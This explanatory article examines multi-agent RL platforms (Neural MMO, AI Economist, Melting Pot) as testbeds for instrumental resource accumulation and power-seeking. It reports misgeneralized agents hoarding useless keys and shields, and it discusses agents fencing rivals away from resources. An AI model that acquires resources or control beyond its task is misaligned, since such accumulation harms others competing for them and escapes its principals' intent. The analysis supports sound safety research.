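# Neural MMO, the AI Economist and Melting Pot as testbeds for resource accumulation

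## What makes a resource worth accumulating

Neural MMO, the AI Economist and Melting Pot are software platforms for multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world. All three contain things to gather, such as food, wood, coins and apples. Researchers built them to study competition, taxation and cooperation, but can also use them to study when and why an artificial agent acquires more than it needs.

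*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du et al., 2019) presented a game world modelled on massively multiplayer online games, where large populations compete for finite resources, as a small-scale version of the arms race among living things. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du et al., 2021) turned it into an open-source research platform, and *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola et al., 2023) added a system that lets users define their own tasks and rewards. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) at Salesforce Research and Harvard sought a way to design tax policy by simulation, and trained workers in a small economy together with a planner that sets the workers' taxes. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021), from DeepMind, introduced a test of how trained agents cope with players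 they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates (worlds without the other players) and more than 250 scenarios (substrates plus unfamiliar players).

### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent here is a program that receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action at each time step. After each step, the environment gives it a reward, which is a number. An episode is a run from start to finish, which may last a fixed number of steps or end when the agent dies. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1, so that distant rewards count less than near ones. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the discounted sum of rewards.

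The value function V(s) is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards. In the first version of Neural MMO, for example, Suarez and colleagues gave agents a reward of 1 for every step alive and set the discount factor γ to 0.99. V is therefore the discounted number of steps until death, which is about 9.6 for an agent with ten steps to live and 100 for one that would live forever. The reward doesn't include food, but a fed agent still has a higher V than a starving one because food postpones death.

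### The safety question

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect agents to gather resources whatever their final goals, because resources help with nearly everything. If they are right, an agent built for some harmless purpose could end up competing with people for money or computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists acquiring tools and resources, for instance by earning money, among the subgoals that serve almost any final goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this goal-independent worth by defining the power of a state as, roughly, the best value an agent can reach from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. An experiment on this expectation needs a world in which resources help with more than one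 goal, because collecting a good that serves only one goal is just part of pursuing that goal.

Philosophers disagree about whether agents will pursue a resource just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money serves many goals but argues that most people would not rob a bank even if they would go unpunished, because they also value fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues conjecture, without extended argument, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever the agent's goal. But Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power ranks all of an agent's options, so in many situations it gives no prediction until someone specifies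 the agent's goals. In a simulated world, the experimenter specifies those goals and can count the resources that agents take.

### Kinds of value

An agent's *stock* of a good is the amount it holds and can carry into later steps, and its *surplus* is the part of that stock beyond what its current task or survival needs. Agents can have different reasons to collect. *Immediate reward value* is the reward the environment gives at the moment of collection, whatever happens to the unit afterwards. A stock has *terminal value* when the reward depends directly on holding it, and *instrumental value* when it helps the agent earn some other reward later. *Option value* is the instrumental value of keeping several future uses open before anyone knows which one the agent will need.

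The marginal value of holding puts a number on one more unit in the bag:

M(k) = V(s with k+1 units) − V(s with k units)

The two states differ only in what the agent is carrying, with the same location, time left and goods still available. M excludes the immediate reward for picking up a unit, so the net gain from fetching another is r + M(k) − c, where r is that reward and c is what the agent loses by fetching the unit, through time, risk or missed opportunities.

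V here means the value that the rules allow under good play. Trained agents often have their own estimate of V, produced by a network called the critic, and it can be badly wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a jump-and-run game where only the coin gives reward. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. The critic learned to assign high value to the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there, with no discernible difference between the two cases. So the worth of a stock has to be determined from the rules, and the agent's estimate of that worth is a separate measurement.

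### One room, four goods

Suppose an agent with an unlimited bag has 100 steps in a room with 60 copies of a single good on the floor.

Suppose the good is an apple that gives a reward of +1 when picked. Then r = 1, and M(k) = 0 for every k, because an apple in the bag gives no further benefit. The agent picks every apple on the floor and finishes with 60. Emptying the bag after every pick is a decent test of whether the stock affects the agent's behaviour, and here the agent would still pick every apple.

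Suppose instead that the resource is a coin and the final score counts the coins the agent holds. Picking up a coin now gives no immediate reward, and with n steps left M(k) = γ^n, which is about 0.6 at 50 steps from the end with γ = 0.99. This value does not shrink as k grows. The agent again finishes with 60 units, and this time the thief would do real damage, but the coins have no use, and the agent accumulates them only because the score counts them. A designer can weaken this incentive by giving coins diminishing returns, as *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) does, so that each further coin adds less to the score.

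Zheng and colleagues reward the agent at each step with the change in its utility since the previous step. Leaving discounting aside, these rewards add up to the same total as giving the whole score at the end. But the reward for a coin now arrives at pickup, as it does for an apple, and the agent receives a negative reward if somebody later takes the coin away. An M(k) that counts only future rewards would therefore be zero for a safely held coin. To capture the coin's terminal value, one has to compute V from the final score, including the rewards already received.

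The third good is a key. Each key opens one door and breaks, each door hides a reward of 10, and the room has three doors. M(k) is therefore positive for the first three keys and zero after that. A perfect player has no reason to take even one step for a fourth key, but an agent can still easily end up with 60. If the keys lie along its path, c is zero too, and nothing in the reward discourages picking them all up. If the room has 60 doors instead of three, the agent needs all 60 keys. Training can also lead an agent to collect that many, which is the more interesting case.

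In the Keys and Chests maze, opening a chest uses up one key, and agents are rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every extra key was useful, then moved them to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys could open nothing and the detour would lower the discounted return. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case with shields, which protect against monsters. Agents trained only in 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, was enough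 to fix this.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that helps explain why training does not remove the habit. If the training levels where the habit and the true goal call for different behavior are rare enough, a policy that follows the habit everywhere still scores within a small margin of the best, so ordinary training may settle on it. The paper proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. In its grid-world experiments, this made the failure rarer but did not always prevent it.

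Thorstad doubts that the key story carries over to more capable systems, and reports that GPT-4o, when asked about collecting keys and ignoring chests, immediately explained why this would be counterproductive. But a sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence of how the same model acts over several hundred moves. Researchers can measure those moves on a platform with storable goods.

Agents can also accumulate too much because they never learn how much is enough. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2025) uses small grid worlds where agents lose points for having too much or too little food or drink, while gold and silver count without limit. When food had no upper limit, agents trained with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, scored about 19.9 per step, level with hand-written rules. When agents lost points for both hunger and overeating, DQN scored about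 −91, no better than random moves, while hand-written rules scored 8.2. These averages don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, but DQN found food so well in the unlimited version that starvation is probably not the cause.

A large pile of apples, coins or keys is therefore not evidence that an agent values resources in general. If apples no longer earn reward, coins no longer count toward the goal, or the doors are removed, the agent has no reason to collect that item after retraining.

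The last good is money. For the first half of the episode the agent can gather coins without knowing what they are for. Then gathering ends, and the environment draws a shopping list with one item on it: bread for 1 coin, a lamp for 3 or a boat for 6, all equally likely. Buying the listed item pays 10, and leftover coins are worth nothing. At the moment gathering ends, the values are these:

| Coins held (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
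|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, V | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Value of one more coin, M(k) | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

If each coin costs 0.5 to fetch, gathering six coins nets 7 on average, three nets about 5.2 and one nets 2.8. The best plan is therefore to gather six, although the average item costs only 3.3 coins, and the agent ends up with a surplus in two episodes out of three. If the agent sees the list at the start, it gathers 1, 3 or 6 coins and never has any left over. The surplus thus depends on when the agent sees the list, which would make no difference to the apples or the scored coins. It also depends on the cost of fetching, since at 1.5 per coin the best stock drops to three.

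Money stays useful when an agent's goal changes, as long as money can buy the new goal. But once the agent can pay for its goal, more money is worth nothing to it. It would have reason to accumulate without limit only under further conditions, such as prices with no ceiling or rivals who bid them up. The amount also matters for the safety argument because, as Thorstad stresses, seeking some resources is very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity.

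### Four questions for a platform

The room yields four questions to put to any good in any platform.

1. Can the agent store it? If a unit disappears at pickup, no stock can form, and heavy collecting is apple picking.
2. Does the reward function count the holding itself? If it does, the agent has a reason to pile the good up before any use for it comes into play, and the size of the pile mostly reflects the scoring rule.
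3. Does it have several uses? A good with one use is a key, however many of them the agent carries. Tarsney's result applies here too: whether wood is more useful than iron may depend on the goals, so the experimenter has to fix the set of goals before calling either one generally useful.
4. Does the agent learn the use only after the chance to acquire has passed? If it knows the list in advance it can gather the exact amount, and if it can go back for more later, there is less reason to hold anything now.

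A surplus points to option value when the answers are yes, no, yes and yes. The answers depend on the good and the reward function, not on the platform as a whole. Neural MMO users can write their own rewards, so the same gold can have terminal value in one experiment and option value in another.

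## The AI Economist's rules: what coin, wood and stone are worth

Of the three platforms, the AI Economist is the easiest to judge by these questions, because Zheng and colleagues list what every action uses up and the agents' reward is a short formula. The formula includes coin but not wood or stone.

### How the economy runs

The platform's multi-step economy, Gather-Trade-Build, has four agents on a map of 25 by 25 cells, or ten agents on a map of 40 by 40. An episode, which Zheng and colleagues liken to a working career, lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. At each step an agent can move to a neighbouring cell, place an order on the market, build, or do nothing.

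Wood and stone appear on source cells. An agent collects a unit by stepping onto a source cell that has one, and may receive a bonus unit, with a chance that depends on its gather-skill. An empty cell has a 1% chance of refilling at each step, so a refill takes about 100 steps on average. Even if agents empty a cell as soon as it refills, it yields only about ten units in an episode. On the Open-Quadrant map, water separates four quadrants joined by passages. One quadrant has wood, one has stone, one has both and one has neither.

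Building houses is the only activity that creates coin. An agent can spend one wood and one stone to build a house on the cell where it stands, and receives between 10 and 30 coins for it. The amount equals the agent's build-skill, which differs between agents and stays fixed during an episode. In their first paper, Zheng and colleagues used payoffs of 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house, and described the money as coming from a wider economy outside the simulation. Trade and taxes move coin between agents, and nothing destroys it.

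Agents trade through a continuous double auction, a market that pairs buyers with sellers as their orders come in. Each order is for one unit of wood or stone, at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins. A trade happens when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's ask, at the price of whichever order came first, so a buyer who bids 8 for a stone already on offer at 3 pays 3. Unfilled orders expire after 50 steps. An agent can have at most five open orders per resource, and cannot bid coins or offer goods that it doesn't have. All agents start with 0 coins, so nobody can pay for wood or stone until an agent has earned coins by building a house.

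Actions also add to an agent's labour total, which never goes down. Moving one step or gathering adds 0.21 units, placing an order adds 0.05 and building a house adds 2.1, so ten steps add as much as building a house. Standing still adds none.

### Coin counts for itself

Each agent's utility at any moment is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L

where C is the coin it holds, L is its labour total so far, and η (eta) sets how quickly extra coin loses its worth. Zheng and colleagues use η = 0.23. One more coin then adds about C^(−0.23) to utility, which is 0.59 for an agent with 10 coins, 0.35 with 100 and 0.20 with 1,000. The figure keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so if labour were free an agent would always be better off with more coin.

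Because each reward is the change in u, the rewards over an episode of H steps add up to

(u_1 − u_0) + (u_2 − u_1) + … + (u_H − u_(H−1)) = u_H − u_0

Without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel when an agent's rewards are summed. An agent that starts with no coin and no labour has u_0 = −1.30, so its total reward is its final utility plus 1.30. Coin therefore has terminal value, and an agent is rewarded for holding 1,000 coins even if it never spends them.

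Zheng and colleagues adapted their measure of utility from optimal tax theory, where people get utility from consumption, or what they spend their money on. In the simulation, the stock of coin plays the role of consumption, according to a footnote in the first paper. The AI Economist has no shops, meals or retirement, so the coin an agent holds at the end of its career stands in for all of them. An agent that seems to be hoarding coin is therefore consuming, in the model's terms. The substitution is imperfect because an agent can still buy wood and stone with coin that has already counted as consumption.

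In training, Zheng and colleagues discount rewards with γ = 0.998, a value they chose for practical reasons and did not tune further. The cancellation is then incomplete, and the total becomes

γ^H·u_H + (1−γ)·(γ·u_1 + γ²·u_2 + … + γ^(H−1)·u_(H−1)) − γ·u_0

The final utility has a weight of only about 0.14 here, and the utilities at all earlier steps share about 0.86. A discounting agent is in effect scored on a weighted average of its utility throughout the episode, with the early steps counting most. If anything, this strengthens the terminal value of coin, because the score counts the agent's holding at every step and not just the last. Agents also have a reason to get rich early, because the reward for a coin earned at step 100 has a weight of 0.82, against 0.17 for one earned at step 900.

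### When another house stops paying

Take an agent with 100 coins and a build-skill of 22.2. Its next house raises the coin part of its utility by

(122.2^0.77 − 100^0.77)/0.77 ≈ 7.5

and costs 2.1 in building labour, which leaves 5.4. Even if the agent needs ten steps of moving and gathering to collect the materials, at another 2.1, the house is clearly worth it.

By the same calculation, an agent with 1,000 coins and a build-skill of 11.3 gains about 2.3 in utility from a house, still 0.2 more than the labour of building it. But gathering the one wood and one stone takes at least another 0.42 in labour, so the house is a net loss and the agent does best by doing nothing.

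The same arithmetic gives the stock of coin at which each agent in the first paper should stop. The table leaves out discounting, taxes and trade.

| Coins per house | Stops at, if the materials are already in the bag | Stops at, if collecting them takes ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | about 1,500 | about 70 |
| 13.3 | about 3,050 | about 145 |
| 16.5 | about 7,800 | about 375 |
| 22.2 | about 28,350 | about 1,380 |

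The most skilled agent earns about twice as much per house as the least skilled, but its stopping point is about twenty times higher. Because η is small, utility flattens so slowly that it takes a very large difference in wealth to offset a modest difference in pay. Some of these stopping points are also out of reach. A house takes at least four steps (two to gather, one to reach a free cell and one to build), so without bonus units an agent can build at most 250 in an episode, worth 5,550 coins at the highest of these payoffs. With free materials, the most skilled agent runs out of time long before it reaches its stopping point.

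Zheng and colleagues expected this stopping point to matter for people too. In their experiments with human participants, they showed on screen how many more houses a player could profitably build in the current tax year, and in the exit survey they asked whether players had built more than recommended.

With η = 0, every coin would be worth the same to an agent, and any agent that gained from building one house would keep building until the episode ended. Zheng and colleagues tuned η, the labour each action requires and the agents' skills until incomes under US federal taxes roughly matched the country's 2018 distribution. How much an agent accumulates therefore depends heavily on these calibrated values.

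### Wood and stone

The utility function doesn't include wood or stone, so any wood or stone an agent has left at step 1,000 is worth nothing. Before then, they are worth the coin the agent can earn by building houses with them or selling them.

The value of wood and stone depends on who holds them. Suppose two agents with 100 coins each have build-skills of 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house. At that wealth, the 2.1 labour for a house offsets about 6 coins of income. One wood and one stone are then worth about 5 coins to the less skilled agent if it builds, and up to about 16 to the more skilled one. Both gain if the less skilled agent sells the pair to the other at any price between those figures, which is why trained agents divide into gatherers and builders.

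A house takes both wood and stone, so either one alone is worth less than half a pair to an agent that can't get the other. Zheng and colleagues built a map called Split-World to create this situation. Water divides it into a top half with wood and stone and a bottom half with only stone. An agent in the bottom half can't build a house unless it buys wood from the top. If it can neither buy wood nor sell its stone, the stone is useless, however much it has.

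The parameter list contains no carrying limit, and agents lose no utility by holding goods, but gathering them takes labour. For an agent with 100 coins, the 0.21 labour for one unit is equivalent to about 0.6 coins, so an agent that collects far more than it can use loses utility on each surplus unit. The spare keys in the earlier example, by contrast, took no extra effort to collect when they lay on the agent's path.

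In the version for human players, Zheng and colleagues counted labour only for building, not for gathering. They also removed trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. The first paper reproduces a sample of the closing screen, which shows totals of 79.61 coins, no wood and 101 stone. The sample may be just a test entry, and the totals cover several games. Still, the stone was surplus, because collecting it added no labour and, without wood or a market, it could not earn the player anything.

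### What coin can buy

Coin counts toward utility, and its only other use is to buy wood and stone. An agent can then earn coin by building with these materials or try to resell them at a higher price.

The first few coins have some instrumental value because they buy materials. A skilled builder who pays 5 coins for a wood and 5 for a stone gets 22.2 back within a few steps and saves the labour of fetching them. But an agent soon has all the working capital it needs. It can have at most five open orders for each resource, at a top price of 10, so it can never have more than 100 coins on offer at once. It could use more only by buying repeatedly without building in between, and if its build-skill is above 20, the income from each house covers the next wood and stone even at the top price. Nearly all the value of the thousandth coin is therefore terminal.

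An agent cannot buy a higher build-skill, a better tool or a larger view of the map. The published rules also contain no interest on savings, no decay of stored goods and no upkeep for houses, so a stock neither grows nor shrinks on its own. *EconGym* (2025), a newer platform for economic tasks, calls the AI Economist's world of wood and stone "far from real-world complexity". That complaint is about whether learned policies would transfer to real economies. A simple world would be an advantage for studying accumulation if it had the right parts, but this one lacks a second reason to want money.

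Researchers can add new uses for coin to the AI Economist. Its code, Salesforce's *Foundation* (2020), builds each world from components, which each add some dynamics and the related actions. Dizaji (2024) added trade in houses and house-building skills, so that coin could buy more than materials. Salesforce has since archived the code, which was last changed in August 2023. Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2024) offer EconoJax, a simplified and much faster alternative written in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing.

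### Houses as barriers

A builder earns coin from a house only once. The builder can't carry the house, and the standard rules give no way to sell it. But it stays on the map until the end of the episode, and only its owner can walk through it.

That makes houses the only asset in this economy that changes what others can reach. Agents can't move diagonally, so twelve houses can enclose a three-by-three block of cells in open ground. Fewer would be needed near a passage between quadrants or a strip of water. Even the least skilled agent in the first paper would earn about 136 coins from building the twelve houses, so the fence pays for itself and the only extra effort is the walking. An agent can't build on a source cell, but it can enclose one so that no other agent can collect the wood.

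Agents get no direct reward for shutting others out. An enclosure helps its builder only by securing extra wood and stone or raising the price they sell for, and it can backfire if the builder relies on buying from the agents it has shut out. Zheng and colleagues report that people blocked one another more often than trained agents did, and sometimes trapped rivals in corners. They attribute this partly to the lack of trading in the human version and partly to a common intuition that fencing off resources must be a good strategy. The trained agents learned a strategy without blocking, and had a market in which they could profit from their neighbours' gathering. Because the two versions had different rules as well as different players, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from human habit and how much from the lack of trading.

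A researcher looking for something like power-seeking in Gather-Trade-Build would learn more from the layout of the houses than from the coin totals, since agents have no built-in reason to use houses to fence anything in.

### Taxes on coin

At the start of each tax year, a planner (a tax formula or a trained network) sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, every agent pays tax on its income and receives an equal share of the revenue. The first paper uses the 2018 US brackets, with 1,000 dollars converted to one coin. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, so under the US schedule an agent with an income of 100 coins pays 10% on the first 9.7, 12% on the part up to 39.475, 22% on the part up to 84.2 and 24% on the rest, for a total of 18.2 coins.

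Taxes lower the terminal value of the next coin an agent earns but never reduce it to zero, because the revenue is split equally among all agents. With four agents, a taxpayer gets back a quarter of what it pays, so a 24% rate takes 18% of the next coin. Even at 100%, the highest rate the planner can choose, the agent would keep a quarter of the coin, or a tenth if there were ten agents.

Income here means the change in an agent's coin since the start of the year. This has consequences that the word "income" hides:

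- Coin from earlier years is never taxable again. An agent with 1,000 coins that earns nothing all year pays nothing, and still receives its share of the revenue.
- Wood and stone are not income until the agent sells them or builds with them.
- Buying materials lowers the buyer's coin and therefore its income for the year, so a builder can stock up in one year, build in the next and move its profit across the boundary.

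If an agent builds a 22.2-coin house near the end of a good year, at a marginal tax rate of 32%, it pays 7.1 coins of tax on it. If it expects a lean year with a rate of 12%, it can keep the wood and stone for ten more steps, build after the new year, and pay 2.7 coins instead. Waiting loses about 2% of the house's value through discounting, far less than the tax it saves. Trained agents learned to shift income between years in some tax regimes. Zheng and colleagues distinguish this from tax evasion because agents cannot hide income from the planner. The planner can also see the stored wood, but the tax rule ignores it.

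Around the turn of the tax year, a full bag of wood and stone can be worth holding for reasons other than greed or a bad estimate of need. Anyone counting surpluses in this economy should first check when in the tax year they occur.

### The four questions answered

| | Coin | Wood and stone | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent store it? | Yes | Yes | No, it stays on the map |
| Does the reward count the holding? | Yes | No | No, it pays once |
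| Does it have several uses? | Only buying wood and stone | Building or selling, both for coin | Blocking others, after the payment |
| Does the agent learn the use too late to acquire more? | No | No, with a partial exception | No |

Prices and tax rates are the exception. An agent sees its own build-skill from the beginning, and the recipe for a house never changes, so it always knows which materials it needs. But when the planner adapts its rates, the agent doesn't know next year's rates until the year begins, and it never knows for certain what wood will sell for 50 steps from now. If it keeps materials in its inventory, it can wait to see the rates and then either build at once or wait another year.

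This option value is probably small, because the agent can still gather after the new rates appear, so a stock only saves it time. The fixed US tax schedule is a rough comparison, because agents can learn its rates in advance. If agents carried more wood and stone into a new year under an adaptive planner than under fixed taxes, uncertainty might be the reason. But the average rates would also differ, so a researcher would have to hold them equal before drawing that conclusion.

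## Neural MMO's rules: what food, equipment and gold are worth

Neural MMO's default reward is −1 for dying and 0 at every other step. Unless users replace this reward, food, equipment and gold are worth something to an agent only if they postpone death. The AI Economist, by contrast, scores its agents on the coin they hold.

In its standard setting, Neural MMO 2.0 places 128 agents on a map of 128 by 128 tiles for 1,024 steps, or ticks. They share it with 128 non-player characters (NPCs), scripted creatures that are stronger nearer the centre. The *NMMO Gameplay Narrative* in the platform's wiki explains the rules, and the configuration reference lists the constants, which users can change.

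### Food and water

Each agent's health, food and water start at 100 and cannot go higher. Food and water fall by 5 per tick. An agent loses 10 health per tick when either food or water is at zero and 20 when both are, so an agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 25 ticks.

Agents refill their water meter by standing next to water, which never runs out. They refill their food meter by stepping on a foliage tile, which then has a 2.5% chance of growing back each tick and so takes 40 ticks on average. A full meter lasts 20 ticks, so each agent needs to rotate between at least two foliage tiles, and more in practice because regrowth is random.

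Every 5 units of food delay hunger by one tick, up to the meter's maximum of 100. The upper half of the meter does more for a wounded agent, because health recovers by 10 per tick while food and water are both above half. Once the meter is full, extra food has no value. An agent with 80 food gets only 20 from a foliage tile that could have given it 100 a little later.

An agent can therefore secure a large food supply only by controlling the land where food grows. Suarez and colleagues noted in 2021 that strong fighters can keep other agents out of resource-rich regions. A researcher who counted only what agents carry would miss this control of land, just as they would miss the houses in the AI Economist.

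According to Neural MMO's release notes, version 1.2 let agents that had gathered a lot store more food and water. In version 2.0 the limit is fixed, and an agent can only build a larger reserve by carrying rations.

### Twelve slots

An agent can carry 12 items, including the armour it wears and the weapon it holds. Any amount of ammunition of the same type and level counts as one item. Items come in ten levels, and an agent can use an item only if it has a skill of at least that level. Any skill counts for armour, rations and potions, but weapons, tools and ammunition require the matching skill.

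Agents get rations from fish and potions from herbs. A level-1 ration adds 55 to both food and water, enough for 11 ticks, and a level-10 ration adds 100. Potions restore the same amounts of health. Twelve level-1 rations would feed an agent for 132 ticks with no food or water nearby, about an eighth of an episode. Each additional ration is worth less than the one before, because it helps only on longer trips away from food and water. If foliage and water are always close by, an additional ration is worth nothing.

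Equipment has real instrumental value under a survival objective because other agents and NPCs can kill. Leaving aside a 50% bonus for attacking a target's weakness, the damage from a hit is

offence × 15 / (15 + defence)

A hit with an offence of 30 takes 30 health from an agent with no defence, so the fourth hit kills it. With a defence of 30 the agent loses 10 health per hit and dies on the tenth, and with a defence of 60 it loses 6 and dies on the seventeenth. Each extra point of defence reduces damage by less than the last, but the number of hits an agent can survive grows steadily, so armour keeps its value as it gets better. A second hat of the same level adds no defence because an agent can wear only one.

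Suarez and colleagues found in 2021 that agents rewarded only for survival learned to seek out harmless NPCs, which gave them combat experience and armour. In that version agents automatically put on any armour better than their own. They could not accumulate spare equipment until version 1.6, which introduced the item system and the market.

An agent can hold one weapon or one tool at a time. A weapon makes its attacks stronger. A tool lets it gather goods of the tool's level and gives 30 defence regardless of level. Each of the three combat styles beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent with both a bow and a wand can sometimes choose the style its opponent is weak against, but a second bow of the same level adds nothing.

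Attacks use up ammunition. An agent can attack only once per tick, so if each attack uses one arrow, an archer with 300 ticks left can shoot at most 300. Any further arrows are useful only to sell, even though they take up no extra space.

Agents also build up skill levels, which take up no slot and which they cannot sell or give away. Each level adds 5 to damage or defence and unlocks better items. In the configuration, a fisher reaches level 2 after three catches and level 10 after 58, while a fighter needs 30 attacks for level 2 and 579 for level 10. On the wiki's slower scale, a fighter would need 2,560 attacks to reach level 10, more than it could make in 1,024 ticks. Experimenters should check the constants in the code before deciding how much skill an agent needs.

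### From gathering to better loot

Suárez and colleagues describe a cycle in which agents use tools to gather resources, make items and weapons from them, fight with the weapons, and win armour and better tools. Gathering and crafting are a single action, so harvesting a tree yields finished arrows. The tool's level sets the level of the arrows, and stronger arrows help an archer beat stronger NPCs. NPCs carry gold, along with armour and tools that match their own level.

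Each resource tile yields goods for two kinds of fighter. A tree yields arrows for archers and, in 2.5% of harvests, a spear for close combat. Ore yields whetstones for close combat and sometimes a wand for mages, and crystal yields runes for mages and sometimes a bow. A woodcutter who fights with a bow therefore has no direct use for the spears it finds and has to get a new bow elsewhere. Suarez and Isola (2022), in *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, designed the professions so that agents in each one have to buy goods they cannot produce, hoping that agents would learn to specialize.

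Agents trade on a global market, so a buyer doesn't have to be near the seller. The seller picks one of 99 prices, and other agents see the offer from the next tick. If several agents try to buy the same item, a randomly chosen one gets it.

### Gold

Agents get gold by selling goods and by defeating NPCs, each of which starts with as much gold as its level. Gold's value is instrumental, since agents cannot eat or wear it and a survival objective does not reward it. *The Third Neural MMO Challenge*, a competition proposal by Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), nevertheless calls gold "inherently valuable" because it is the only currency.

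The same proposal lists gold as a personal property of the agent, like health, so it takes up no inventory slot and the rules set no practical limit on how much an agent can hold. An agent with gold can buy a potion during a fight, or a ration when it is far from food, instead of carrying them in advance.

Gold helps an agent survive only if other agents sell those goods at a price it can pay. If a potion costs 4 gold and an agent needs only one, the fourth coin lets it buy the potion and the fifth adds nothing. If no agent has learned to sell, gold is worth nothing for survival, however much an agent has. Its value therefore depends on what other agents have learned as well as on the rules. One entrant in the 2023 competition saw agents fail to use their gold at all.

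The value of any stock depends on what happens to it when its owner dies. According to the release notes for version 1.5, players and NPCs drop the equipment they are wearing when they die. The wiki for version 2.0 mentions looting but doesn't explain what happens to a dead agent's bag or gold. If the killer gets the gold, holding a lot of it is dangerous, especially since the 2022 proposal lets agents see how much gold others nearby hold. If the gold disappears, death is the only way it leaves the economy, because purchases just move it between agents. Gold stocks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule a version follows.

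### A thirteenth item

An agent with a full bag can neither harvest nor loot. Suppose an archer is wearing a hat, a top and a bottom, holding a bow, and carrying a stack of arrows, an axe, a spear it found while cutting wood, and five level-1 rations. These items fill all 12 slots. Its food and water are both at 80, and it is standing next to a fish that would give it a sixth ration.

The archer can eat a ration to make room for the fish, but that would raise its food and water meters by only 20 each, out of a possible 55. After catching the fish, it would again have five rations and would have gained only four ticks of food and water. If it waits seven ticks, its meters will be down to 45 and a ration will be worth the full 11 ticks, but another agent may have taken the fish by then.

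An agent can list a spear for sale, but the spear stays in its bag until somebody buys it, and the offer lapses after five ticks. Under the rules in the beta edition of Neural MMO's *Game Wiki*, an item left the bag as soon as the agent listed it, so agents could have used the market as free storage by asking prices that nobody would pay.

The archer can also destroy the spear. That frees the slot at once, but the archer loses whatever the spear would have sold for.

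Let G be the value of the gold it would get for the spear, R the value of another ration, q the chance that the spear sells within five ticks, and s the chance that the fish is still there afterwards. Destroying the spear now is worth R. Offering it first, and destroying it only if it doesn't sell, is worth qG + sR. Offering it first is therefore better when

qG > (1 − s)R

With q at 20% and s at 90%, the archer should try to sell if the gold is worth more than half a ration. It might also avoid destroying anything, because by the time the offer lapses the archer is nearly hungry enough to eat a ration without waste.

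Gold and ammunition can accumulate without limit, but a bag holds at most 12 other items, so a count of those items will never exceed 12 however strongly an agent tends to accumulate. Once the bag is full, the marginal value of a new item is its own value minus that of the least useful item the agent would have to give up.

### The fog

*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) reports on a competition in which agents from 16 populations tried to survive by collecting resources and defeating opponents. In that version of the game, a fog closed in from the edges of the map starting at tick 240, advancing one tile every 16 ticks. On a map 128 tiles wide, it would leave a clear square 30 tiles wide by tick 1,024, about 5% of the map. The fog damages agents inside it, so the survivors crowd together among the strongest NPCs. The fog is off by default in version 2.0.

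The fog makes a stock of rations more valuable, since foliage becomes scarce as the safe area shrinks. Agents can learn its timetable in advance, so preparing for it is ordinary planning for a deadline. Discounting weakens the incentive to prepare. With the γ of 0.99 used in 2019, a reward at tick 240 is worth only 9% of its full value at the start of the episode, and one at tick 500 less than 1%. If agents trained this way fail to stock up early, the reason may be discounting rather than a failure to understand the fog.

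### How the objective changed

In 2019 agents received a reward of 1 for every tick they stayed alive. By 2021 the default was a reward of −1 for dying. These objectives are nearly equivalent. For an agent with n ticks to live, V is (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) under the first and −γ^n under the second, and adding 1 to the second value and dividing by 1 − γ gives the first. Apart from a tiny difference at the end of an episode, both objectives rank any two situations the same way, so a ration or a hat has the same relative worth under both.

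The 2021 version also offered an optional achievement system. It gave, for example, a small reward for a first piece of armour, a medium one for defeating three other players and a large one for crossing the whole map. Agents could earn each reward only once per episode, so armour had a value beyond protection only the first time an agent got it. The 2022 proposal planned to score teams on achievements, but the competition itself ranked agents by survival, with 0.5 points for each kill. Weapons could therefore earn points as well as keep their owner alive.

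Suárez and colleagues concluded that the survival objective was too broad and always favoured a few dominant strategies. Even the best entries had not learned to use all of the game's systems. Version 2.0 therefore lets users write their own objectives as predicates, short functions that check the state of the game and return a number from 0 to 1. A result of 1 means the task is complete, and partial progress can earn smaller rewards.

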